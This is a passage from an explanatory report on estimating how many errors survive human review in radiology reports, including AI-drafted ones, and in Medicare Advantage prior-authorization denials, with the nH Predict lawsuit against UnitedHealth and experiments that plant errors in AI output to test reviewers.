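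Selective reporting can raise the measured discrepancy rate. McEnery, Riley and Steele, in *Comparison of Error Detection Rates in Mandatory vs. Voluntary Professional Peer Review*, compared two procedures at MD Anderson, a Houston cancer hospital. Software assigned some earlier reports for mandatory review, and radiologists could score any others voluntarily. Between November 2010 and March 2013, radiologists recorded a discrepancy in 2.37% of 77,723 voluntary reviews and 1.11% of 46,391 mandatory ones. McEnery and colleagues explain the difference by saying that radiologists will interrupt their work to record a colleague's mistake but often don't bother to record that they agree. If the mandatory rate applied to both groups, the voluntary figures would be missing about 88,000 reports with which a radiologist had silently agreed.

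The gap was wider for scores of 3 or 4, at 1.07% of voluntary reviews and 0.35% of mandatory ones. That fits the explanation, since a serious mistake is a stronger reason to file a voluntary review.

The mandatory rate could still be too low. Radiologists at MD Anderson could agree with one click but had to type a reason to disagree. RADPEER reviewers also see the signed report, so they know what to expect in the images, and they can often see which colleague signed it. Some critics attribute the programme's low rates to a reluctance to criticise colleagues. One study of the written comments on reports with a score of 1 found criticisms that should have received a 2. The Edmonton reviewers gave a 2 in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 1.4% to 3.6% in other published results.

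Lim and colleagues removed most of these pressures. Three chest radiologists in Seoul scored reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing whether a radiologist or one of five AI models had written them. They gave the radiologists' reports the worst score, 3b, in 13.9% of ratings. This figure can't be taken as the rate of serious errors in ordinary reports, because all these patients had needed a CT scan on the same day, two thirds of their X-rays were abnormal, and the reports, many of them written by residents, had a median length of five words. It shows how far a rate can rise when reviewers are blinded and the cases are difficult.

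Whether the second radiologist sees the signed report probably matters even more when AI drafted it, because an escaped error has already got past one radiologist who read the text beside the images. A second radiologist who reads it the same way is likely to miss the error too, so a reading from the images alone is a better test.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose a department randomly selects 300 of the AI-drafted reports its radiologists signed last year, and second readers find no errors in them. Some of the other signed reports could still contain errors. If 1% of all the reports did, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. An error rate of 1% is therefore about the highest that is compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence level.

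Under the rule of three, if n random cases contain no errors, the 95% upper limit for the true error rate is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate r, which gives roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a department signs 100,000 reports a year and 1,000 contain errors, auditors could still find none in a random sample of 300. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 random reports without an error.

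The rule holds only if the second readers recognise every error in the sample. If they recognise only half, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 reports with no errors found doubles to 2%.

Even when an audit finds errors, the estimated error rate can be very uncertain. Nine errors in 300 reports give a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 5.6%. Thirty-six errors in 1,200 reports give the same rate with a narrower interval, roughly 2.1% to 4.1%. Precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on how many reports the department signs, so a large hospital needs about as many second readings as a small one.

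A larger sample doesn't correct for bias in which cases get reviewed. In Edmonton, reviewers skipped 536 of the assigned cases. If 5% of those had contained a serious discrepancy, the rate for all assigned cases would have been 1.6% instead of 0.6%, above the published confidence interval of 0.3% to 1.1%.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Comparing what two imperfect readers find can sometimes show how much both have missed. Biologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

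In an audit, two radiologists check the same signed reports separately. The first finds a errors, the second finds b, and m errors appear on both lists. If the readers work independently, the share of the first reader's errors that the second also finds, m/a, should equal the share of all N errors that the second finds, b/N. Rearranging gives

N = ab/m

If one reader finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 of those are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together they find 80 different errors, so about 20 remain undiscovered.

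The formula is inaccurate when some errors are harder to see than others. In an invented set of 100 errors, 50 are easy to see and 50 are hard. Each reader independently finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, the results would be as follows.

| | Errors | Found by each reader | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 32 | 2 |
| Hard | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
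| Total | 100 | 45 | 32.5 | 42.5 |

The estimate is 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. Together the readers found 57.5 different errors, so the estimate implies that they missed about five. They actually missed more than 42. The large overlap that makes them look thorough comes almost entirely from the easy errors.

Radiologists tend to miss the same findings. In one study of 20 chest CT scans, included in Geijer and Geijer's review, a single radiologist found 50% of the lung nodules and two together found 63%. If their misses were independent, two would be expected to find 75%. The capture-recapture formula is based on independent readings, so here it would give only about 68% of the true number of nodules.

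The same thing happens when an AI replaces one reader. Suppose the table describes 100 abnormalities on a set of scans, and the AI and the radiologist each find 45. The 42.5 that neither reports are omissions in the AI's draft that remain after sign-off, but the formula again gives only about five. An AI trained to write reports from radiologists' past reports is likely to miss what radiologists miss. Other software may have different weaknesses. In the nodule study, one radiologist with a detection program found 76% to 85% of nodules, more than two radiologists found together. The program may have missed different nodules than the radiologists did, or it may have just found more.

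Capture–recapture also requires a radiologist who has not seen the AI's draft. If the radiologist works from the draft, keeps every finding in it and adds some, then all the AI's findings are also on the radiologist's list, so m = a and the formula reduces to N = b. The estimated total then equals the number of abnormalities in the signed report, however many the report missed.

False alarms distort the estimate in the opposite direction. If each reader objects to many correct sentences, their lists will have little overlap, and the formula will give a high estimate of hidden errors. The three radiologists who checked MAIRA-X's reports seldom marked the same sentence, which could mean that many errors remained or that they disagreed about what counted as an error. The overlap doesn't mean much until someone has decided which objections are valid.

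### A statistical method for imperfect reviewers

In *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024) propose a Bayesian method for estimating error rates when no reviewer is fully reliable. Bayesian methods update the probability of a conclusion with each new piece of evidence. Most of the team worked at the company Covera Health.

The method begins with a few hundred examinations that three reviewers each assess. It uses how often radiologists agree about each grade of disease to calculate how likely a given disagreement is to reflect an error in the original report. Suppose the original radiologist graded a knee ligament as normal and a reviewer graded it as moderately injured. In the team's example, there is a 60% probability that the reviewer is right, a 34% probability that the original radiologist is right and a 6% probability that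 both are wrong because the injury is severe. The disagreement therefore counts as 0.66 of an error. A single reviewer then assesses each remaining examination, and the estimated number of errors is the sum of these probabilities.

The team tested the method on simulated data, where it could set the true error rate. It gave 100 simulated radiologists an error rate of 17% and their reviewers rates of 13%, 17% or 22%. Ordinary review by one person overstated the radiologists' error rate by 9.4 percentage points, because it counted the reviewers' own mistakes as the radiologists'. A majority vote of three reviewers overstated it by 2.9 points, and the Bayesian method understated it by 0.6. When all the reviewers had the higher error rate of 22%, single review overstated the rate by 15.1 points and the Bayesian method overstated it by 1.2.

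In the simulation, single review overestimated the error rate, whereas RADPEER's rates look too low. The simulated reviewers had no signed report to influence them and no colleague to offend, so they disagreed freely. A hospital can't assume that its own reviewers will do the same, and the method doesn't correct for a reviewer who sees a problem but still scores the report a 1.

The method also records agreement when the original radiologist and all the reviewers overlook the same faint tear. In the simulation, each radiologist's chance of error depended on the grade of disease and the radiologist's own skill, with no adjustment for scans that are hard for everyone. Äijö and colleagues took their error rates and disease frequencies from 33,989 real examinations, which makes the simulation more realistic, but only a trial that checked the results against biopsies or surgery could show how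 the method performs when radiologists make the same errors.

### Reviews of reports drafted with AI

In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-read signed reports that had begun as AI drafts. Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in the Chicago area, had built a model that drafted a report for every X-ray within seconds. Radiologists could edit the draft or ignore it, but had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently. The study covered 11,980 reports for which radiologists used the model between November 2023 and April 2024. Average documentation time fell from 189 seconds to 160.

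For the quality check, Huang and colleagues drew 400 reports written with the model and 400 that the same radiologists had written before they had it. Half of each group were chest X-rays. Reviewers did not know who had signed a report or whether AI had drafted it, and they never reviewed their own reports. The team told them to interpret the images independently before rating the report, which avoids much of RADPEER's bias. They rated each report from 1 to 4, with separate levels for critical findings, which would change the patient's immediate care, and for less important ones.

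The reviewers found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The team had planned the sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a small standardised effect, which is hard to translate into patients. Roughly, if 3% of the reports written without AI had a critical error, the rate with AI would have to reach about 7.4% for 400 reports in each group to give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If 20% had some error, the rate would have to reach about 28%. The four-point scale and several reviewers make the study somewhat more sensitive than this. The study is good evidence against a large decline in accuracy, but the rate of critical errors could have risen by half without the study detecting it.

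Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to signed reports. There were 17 among the 11,980 reports with AI and 16 among the same number without. With counts this small, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the number with AI rose to about 36. Addenda also include only recorded errors, here at a rate of 0.14%. If 3.5% of Northwestern's reports had significant errors, the rate Merritt and Baram-Clothier found elsewhere, addenda would have recorded about one in 25 of them.

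Like the MASAI trial, the review compares two ways of working and does not measure how many of the AI's errors escaped. Northwestern stored both the drafts and the final reports, so it could check whether each error the reviewers found was already in the draft. It would also have to weight the results by the number of reports each radiologist signed, because the sample represented ten radiologists equally, but one had signed 3,267 of the 11,980 AI-assisted reports and others only a few dozen.

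The study also tested the AI as an alarm for collapsed lungs, using the signed reports as ground truth. The AI flagged 24 of the 33 urgent cases that radiologists had reported, a sensitivity of 73%. This figure excludes any case that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial with 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. For each patient, one junior radiologist edited an AI draft and another wrote a report without it. Five experienced radiologists then scored how well each report agreed with the final one, using a five-point scale based on RADPEER. The average score was 4.30 with AI and 4.14 without, a difference of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.20). The interval is narrow enough that the trial could have detected a difference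 of about 0.06 points, but an average score does not show how many reports had a serious error.

These scores also apply to the reports before final sign-off. A senior radiologist reviewed both versions and signed the final report, which served as the reference. If the senior radiologist accepted an error from the AI-assisted version, that version would have scored higher for matching the reference. Junior radiologists with AI diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% for those without. The AI may have helped them recognise real pneumonia or led them to report it where there was none. Determining which would require a reference independent of both reports.

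The Seoul study scored AI drafts that nobody had edited or signed, so it gives a sense of how much radiologists may have to catch. The share of ratings that were 3b ranged from 5.3% for the best of the five models to 43.0% for the worst, compared with 13.9% for the radiologists. These raw error rates can't be combined with Northwestern's results to calculate an escape fraction, because the patients, models and scoring all differed.

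### Peer learning

Some radiologists have stopped trying to estimate error rates. In *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, Donnelly, Larson and colleagues (2018) recommend that departments collect instructive mistakes, tell the radiologist concerned in confidence and discuss the cases at regular conferences without naming anyone. They would abolish numerical scores, which in their experience led radiologists to argue about the number instead of the mistake.

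They object that random audits take a lot of time and rarely find the serious errors, which more often come to light when a referring doctor asks a question, a pathologist's result contradicts the report or someone complains. The four authors, from different institutions, disagreed about whether random audits were still worthwhile. Some of their institutions had dropped them or were considering doing so.

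Itri and colleagues compared random peer review with voluntary case submissions in an abdominal imaging department, according to Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review*. In a year of random review, ten radiologists checked nearly 1,700 cases and found 44 minor discrepancies and no significant or major ones. In a year of voluntary submissions, the department collected 190 cases, including 94 significant and 36 major errors.

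The submitted cases are more useful for learning than the random sample, but they cannot supply an error rate on their own because nobody knows how many similar errors went unnoticed. Applying the rule of three to the random sample puts the upper limit for the rate of serious errors at about 0.18%, provided the reviewers would have recognised and scored them. The 130 serious errors in the submissions would fit within that limit only if they came from more than about 70,000 reports. If the department signed fewer, its random reviewers were probably missing serious errors or scoring them too leniently.

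Donnelly and colleagues object mainly to using unreliable scores to judge individual radiologists. A hospital measuring how often errors remain in its AI-drafted reports after review can pool the results without ranking anyone. Donnelly and colleagues also accept that sampling may be useful in a focused, time-limited improvement campaign, and a blind re-reading of several hundred AI-drafted reports would fit that description.

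Peer review and peer learning can run side by side. On its *RADPEER* page, the American College of Radiology announces a replacement programme, RADPEER QI, that combines them. A department that uses both should keep the submitted cases out of its error rate.

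## Insurance denials overturned on appeal

An appeal against an insurance denial produces a second decision on the same request, which is some evidence of whether the first was right. But appealed denials, like the mistakes that radiologists submit for discussion, are not a random sample, because patients and their doctors choose which ones to contest.

### How an insurer refuses care

Prior authorization means an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay for it. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its beneficiaries are now in Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits under contract. Nearly everyone in these plans needs prior authorization for some services.

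Suppose a woman is in hospital with a broken hip, and her doctor wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility for a few weeks of nursing and therapy. The hospital sends a request to her insurer, which may pass it to a contractor such as naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a naviHealth care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, can approve the request but cannot deny it. Only a medical director, who is a licensed physician, can deny it, so the medical director's decision is the sign-off.

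The woman or her doctor can then ask the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an outside body called the independent review entity. Later stages include a hearing before an administrative law judge. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the insurer or an outside body reverses, fully or partly.

When an insurer approves an admission but stops paying while the patient is still in the facility, the patient appeals by a different route, to an independent Quality Improvement Organization that can restore coverage, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. Statistics on refused admissions don't include these cases.

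### Refused admissions in June 2024

The most detailed figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the study had 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care.

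The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed. So for every 1,000 denials, the insurers overturned 171, upheld nine, and received no appeal on 820.

NaviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed their own requests and 9% for other contractors. It therefore issued nearly 60% of the denials. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97%, which led HHS OIG to ask whether insurers train and supervise their contractors properly. But the overall rate was 95%, so insurers probably overturned more than 90% of the appealed denials that naviHealth hadn't issued, too.

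Appeals over more expensive care succeeded much less often. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a companion report covering the same month, gives overturn rates of 36% for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions, and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, which includes intensive therapy after a stroke. The rehabilitation rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another.

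### Why KFF's figures for 2024 and 2025 differ

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives broader figures. It uses data that all Medicare Advantage insurers submit to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. In 2024, insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

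A 2024 federal regulation requires many insurers to post prior authorization statistics on their websites every year, and the first set was due by 31 March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from the largest insurers in three markets. The overturn rate for 2025 was 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately run Medicaid plans (Medicaid is the public programme for people on low incomes), and 43% in the federal marketplace where people buy their own insurance.

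The Medicare Advantage overturn rates of 80.7% in 2024 and 67% in 2025 do not show that the rate fell, because they cover different insurers and types of request. The 2024 figure covers all insurers and both urgent and ordinary requests. The 2025 figure covers only ordinary requests at six insurers with 69% of enrolment, because the regulation does not require insurers to publish appeal results for urgent requests.

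KFF also averaged the 2024 and 2025 data differently. For 2024 it had the number of appeals and pooled them, so insurers with more appeals had more influence on the result. For 2025 most insurers gave only percentages, which KFF weighted by membership. This change gives Kaiser Permanente far more influence. In 2024 Kaiser had only 0.6 requests per member and its patients appealed just 1.6% of denials, so it contributed very few appeals to the pooled rate. Its overturn rate in 2025 was 40%, the lowest of the six insurers. Centene, which overturned more than 90%, had nearly five times as many requests per member as Kaiser in 2024 and loses influence under the new method.

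The same weighting helps explain why the denial rate in Medicare Advantage seems to have jumped from 7.7% to 12%. UnitedHealth has the most members of any insurer, few requests per member and a high denial rate.

### What appeals can prove

Assume for now that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld denial was right. Write a for the share of denials that patients appeal, v for the overturn rate, and u for the share of never-appealed denials that were wrong. Then

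share of denials that were wrong = av + (1 − a)u

For skilled nursing, av is 0.18 × 0.95, or about 17%. Nobody knows u, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If none of them were wrong, the total is about 17%, and if all of them were, it is 17% plus 82%, or about 99%. Appeals data alone cannot narrow that range.

The table applies the same calculation to the other data. The denial and appeal rates for rehabilitation and long-term acute care are from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), which summarises both of the inspector general's reports.

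| Type of request in Medicare Advantage | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Lower limit for wrong denials | Upper limit for wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term acute care, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |

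The distance between the limits is always 1 − a, so it depends only on the share of denials that patients appeal. The range is wider for nursing denials, where 95% of appeals succeeded, than for long-term acute care denials, where only 36% did, so the higher overturn rate is weaker evidence about denials in general.

The overturn rate is also a poor guide to which kind of request insurers wrongly refuse most often. Insurers denied 12% of nursing requests and appeals overturned 17% of those denials, so insurers wrongly denied at least 2% of all nursing requests. For long-term acute care the minimum is about 8%, because insurers denied a much larger share of requests and patients appealed more of the denials.

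The 2025 figures cannot go in the table because insurers had to publish the share of appeals that succeeded, but not the number of appeals or the share of denials that patients contested.

People disagree about where the true figure falls in these ranges because they disagree about which denials get appealed. Doctors may appeal mainly the strongest cases, in which case most uncontested denials would be sound. But a patient who is ready to leave hospital may not have time to appeal. KFF reports that initial denials delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, and a family facing that delay may take the patient home even when the case is strong. Appeal rates also varied between insurers in 2024, from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, and the merits of the denials seem unlikely to vary that much.

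An insurer could estimate how many of its own denials are wrong by having independent physicians review a random sample of the unappealed ones. If they found that 20% of unappealed nursing denials were wrong, the estimated error rate for all nursing denials would be 17.1% + 0.82 × 20%, or about 34%.

### A random sample of denials

HHS OIG has done a review of this kind, though it covered all services and was not limited to uncontested denials. It published the results in 2022, so the denials are at least two years older than those in the June 2024 study. According to the American Physical Therapy Association, OIG took a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorization denials from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Experts found that 13% of the denials were errors because the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. With a sample of 250, the 95% confidence interval is roughly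 9% to 18%.

The experts counted a denial as an error if the insurer should have approved the request under Medicare's rules, whereas a successful appeal shows only that the insurer changed its decision, for whatever reason. The sample's main advantage is that it also included denials that patients had accepted.

The 13% is close to the lower limit of 9% for all services in 2024. If the 13% still applied that year, and if every overturned denial was an error, then wrongful denials that nobody appealed would make up only about 4% of all denials. About one unappealed denial in 25 would be wrong, compared with four in five appealed denials, so patients and doctors would have to be remarkably good at spotting insurers' mistakes. Alternatively, many overturned denials may not have been errors by the experts' standard, in which case the unappealed denials could include more errors. The two sources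 cover different years and insurers, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right, but it does make an error rate near 98% very hard to believe.

The experts also found mistakes that appeals had not. They reviewed a separate sample of 250 refusals to pay for care already given and found errors in 18%. In one case, an insurer used the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapist and so treated the therapist as outside its network. It recognised this programming error only after the inspector general asked for its data.

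### Reasons for a reversal

The lower limits depend on the assumption that an overturned denial was wrong. But KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document. Suppose the hospital's request for the woman with the broken hip omitted the physical therapist's assessment. The medical director denies it, the hospital appeals with the assessment attached, and the insurer approves. She needed the care all along, but the medical director may have made the right decision based on the original file.

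A denial overturned because of new documents should count in a study of harm to patients, but not in a study of how well medical directors or their software judge the evidence. If a third of the successful nursing appeals depended on new documents, the lower limit for errors of judgement would fall from 17% to 11%. But researchers should not assume that the insurer judged correctly in every such case, because the 2022 review found that some insurers had denied requests for lack of documents they did not need.

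Insurers may also give in to avoid outside review. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent review entity. KFF explains that if the entity disagrees with the insurer, it lowers the plan's star rating, which is the government's public score for plan quality. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to concede nearly all of them than to risk losing at outside review. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that automatic review could help explain why overturn rates are higher in Medicare Advantage than in the Medicaid and marketplace plans, which don't have it.

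That cannot be the whole explanation, since insurers face the same outside review over rehabilitation and long-term acute care and still uphold most of those denials. Insurers may also concede more readily when the care is cheaper. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for long-term acute care, and overturn rates fall as the price rises. The same pattern would appear if the nursing denials were the least justified. Reading the appeal files would help to separate the two explanations, because a reversal based on neither new evidence nor a mistake in the original decision looks more like a concession.

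Errors in the patient's favour never reach an appeal. If a coordinator approves a nursing stay for someone who could safely have gone home, neither the patient nor the facility has any reason to object. Insurers approved 88% of the nursing requests in June 2024, and appeals cannot show how many of those approvals were mistakes. At naviHealth, a coordinator can approve care without involving a physician, so approvals also get less review than denials. The inspector general's 2022 samples contained only denials, so they cannot show mistaken approvals either. An AI that recommended too much care could appear to make no errors in both sets of data.

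### The nH Predict lawsuit

Even a perfect count of wrongful denials would include errors made by people as well as escaped AI errors. The best-known dispute over whether people or AI were responsible for denials began in November 2023, when the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead case, that of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

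The families blame nH Predict, a program that naviHealth developed. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then estimates how long the patient will need care. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement, told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined those who deviated. UnitedHealth denies these allegations.

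The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth knew the program had a 90% error rate. This widely repeated figure is actually an overturn rate, based on the plaintiffs' claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by administrative law judges. They make the claim "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have not yet proved it. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and says the figure appears to relate to data for the whole Medicare Advantage market.

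The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but they took that number from a KFF study of marketplace plans, which cover a different population. An overturn rate proves little when appeals are rare. If the 0.2% figure and the plaintiffs' 90% overturn rate are both correct, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 0.2% (0.2% × 90%) to almost 100%.

In its February 2026 filing, UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict as a planning guide. The program estimates the length of a stay and the help a patient will need afterwards, so coordinators can arrange home care or safety equipment in time. Coordinators also use it when setting dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies for coverage. The company says its medical directors assess each case against Medicare's criteria and do not rely on the program to deny care.

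If that is accurate, the program could still influence denials, because a forecast that is too short could prompt an early review, and each review gives a medical director a chance to end coverage. But the medical director would not be approving the forecast, so a wrong denial would be the director's own error. If the plaintiffs are right and physicians just followed the forecast, the same denial would be an AI error that escaped review, though the outcome of the patient's appeal would be the same in both cases.

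UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization reviews in May 2023, more than a year before the inspector general's June 2024 data, and that naviHealth does not use it for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care. If so, the 97% overturn rate for naviHealth's nursing denials does not measure the program's accuracy. The lawsuit largely concerns patients like Lokken, whose coverage ended during a stay. The inspector general's study of admissions did not cover such decisions.

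### What the court case may reveal

In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records about nH Predict. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers records on how the program works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also supply records about its internal AI review board and about government investigations into its use of AI for these claims. It may withhold the program's source code, data and rules, and the medical guidelines behind it.

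The plaintiffs had asked for the names of everyone involved in ending patients' coverage. UnitedHealth replied that this would include thousands of current and former employees, so Elkins limited the request to the medical directors and coordinators who had dealt with 300 members of the proposed class. Their testimony could show how much weight reviewers gave to the forecasts. But to estimate an escape fraction, an expert would need the forecast and medical file for each patient in a random sample, and Elkins did not say how the parties should choose the 300. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the material will not be public, though some of it may still become public through the case.

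Elkins also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth began reviewing its members' care and using nH Predict for them in the same month, July 2019. The new reviewers, their training and their incentives could all have raised the denial rate without the software.

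A verdict may not provide an error rate either. An earlier ruling dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The case is now mainly a contract dispute over whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A jury could decide whether software or physicians made those decisions without deciding whether they were medically correct.

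The case is moving slowly. UnitedHealth missed the first deadline for producing the documents and got another month, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action and required both sides to be ready for trial by December 2027. These dates may change, because on 1 September Elkins asked both sides to propose a new timetable, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). She also extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer. The amendment concerned a defence against the plaintiffs' method of calculating damages from premiums, as the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*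 (2026) explains. When UnitedHealth filed the new answer on 4 September, the court had not certified a class, and the parties still disputed whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

Humana, which also used nH Predict, and Cigna face similar lawsuits. Cigna's concerns PxDx, a system that allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches.

### Data that would separate AI errors from human ones

Public data do not show which denials involved an algorithm. In most cases they also do not show which service the insurer refused or which contractor reviewed the request. HHS OIG has recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS did not explicitly accept or reject the recommendation. HHS OIG lists it as not yet implemented and expects an update on 7 December 2026. With such data, anyone could calculate the limits for each contractor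 and see whether they changed when the contractor introduced new software.

A more basic problem is that insurers report percentages without the counts behind them. KFF notes that an insurer that reports overturning 0% of denials may have rejected every appeal or received none. A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would require insurers to publish these counts, use standard denominators and report how many requests remained denied after appeal, but it would not require separate figures for each service. CMS is testing more detailed reporting in Medicare Advantage and plans to require it from 2027, but KFF expects the data to take several years to appear.

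Only one of the proposals that KFF describes deals directly with AI. The Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, a bill in Congress, would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. These reports would supply the denominator for an error rate among AI-assisted denials, but they would not show whether the software had recommended a denial or only sorted the paperwork. To show that, insurers would also have to keep the AI's original recommendation with the file that the medical director saw. Independent physicians could then review a random sample of approvals and denials, including denials that nobody appealed.

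## Errors planted in AI output to test reviewers

A planted error is one that an experimenter deliberately puts into AI output to see whether a reviewer corrects it. Because the experimenter knows where the errors are before the review begins, they can calculate the catch rate directly. Physicians who audit a sample of insurance denials, by contrast, first have to work out which ones were wrong.

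The count is right only if the rest of the output is free of errors. To ensure this in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts check 200 randomly chosen emergency reports, then planted 127 errors in half of them. Radiologists, not an AI, had written the reports. Some of the planted errors confused left with right or centimetres with millimetres, and others left a finding out of the conclusion. Three readers also searched for errors that nobody had planted, because a reviewer who spotted one would otherwise seem to have raised a false alarm. The 100 unaltered reports show how often reviewers object to correct text.

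Planting errors tests only the review. It can't show how often the AI makes mistakes, so the raw error rate has to come from another source.

### Four faulty replies to patients

Biro and colleagues ran the simulation in which the average primary care physician missed two thirds of the faulty replies to patients. They published it in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors:

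- One draft misspelled the name of a drug.
- Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The fourth offered general information about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Only five of the 20 physicians dealt with the fourth error, and 13 to 15 failed to correct each error adequately, according to Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. With only 20 physicians, the study could easily have missed a larger difference between the errors. A larger difference might be expected because a misspelled drug name is visible in the text, while a missed emergency takes medical judgement to notice.

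For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unedited. Since 65% to 75% missed each error, 20% to 40% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treats every edited draft as properly checked would therefore overestimate the share of errors its physicians catch.

The physicians' opinions of the drafts were also a poor guide to whether they had missed errors. In a survey afterwards, 95% called the drafts helpful and 75% believed they were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 physicians had sent at least one faulty reply. PcMED Project also reports that 70% considered the drafts accurate.

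Twenty physicians and four errors gave 80 chances to catch a mistake. Even if each chance were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed would run from about 55% to 77%. Recruiting more physicians would narrow that interval, but testing whether the result holds for other mistakes would require a larger set of errors. The physicians also knew that no patient would receive their replies, so they may have been less careful than usual, or they may have been more careful because researchers were watching.

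### The Strasbourg mammography experiment

Researchers can also test reviewers with genuine errors if they already know the right answers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) used mammograms from 220 women in Strasbourg, France. Pathologists had confirmed cancer in 85 of the women, and the others had two years of normal follow-up.

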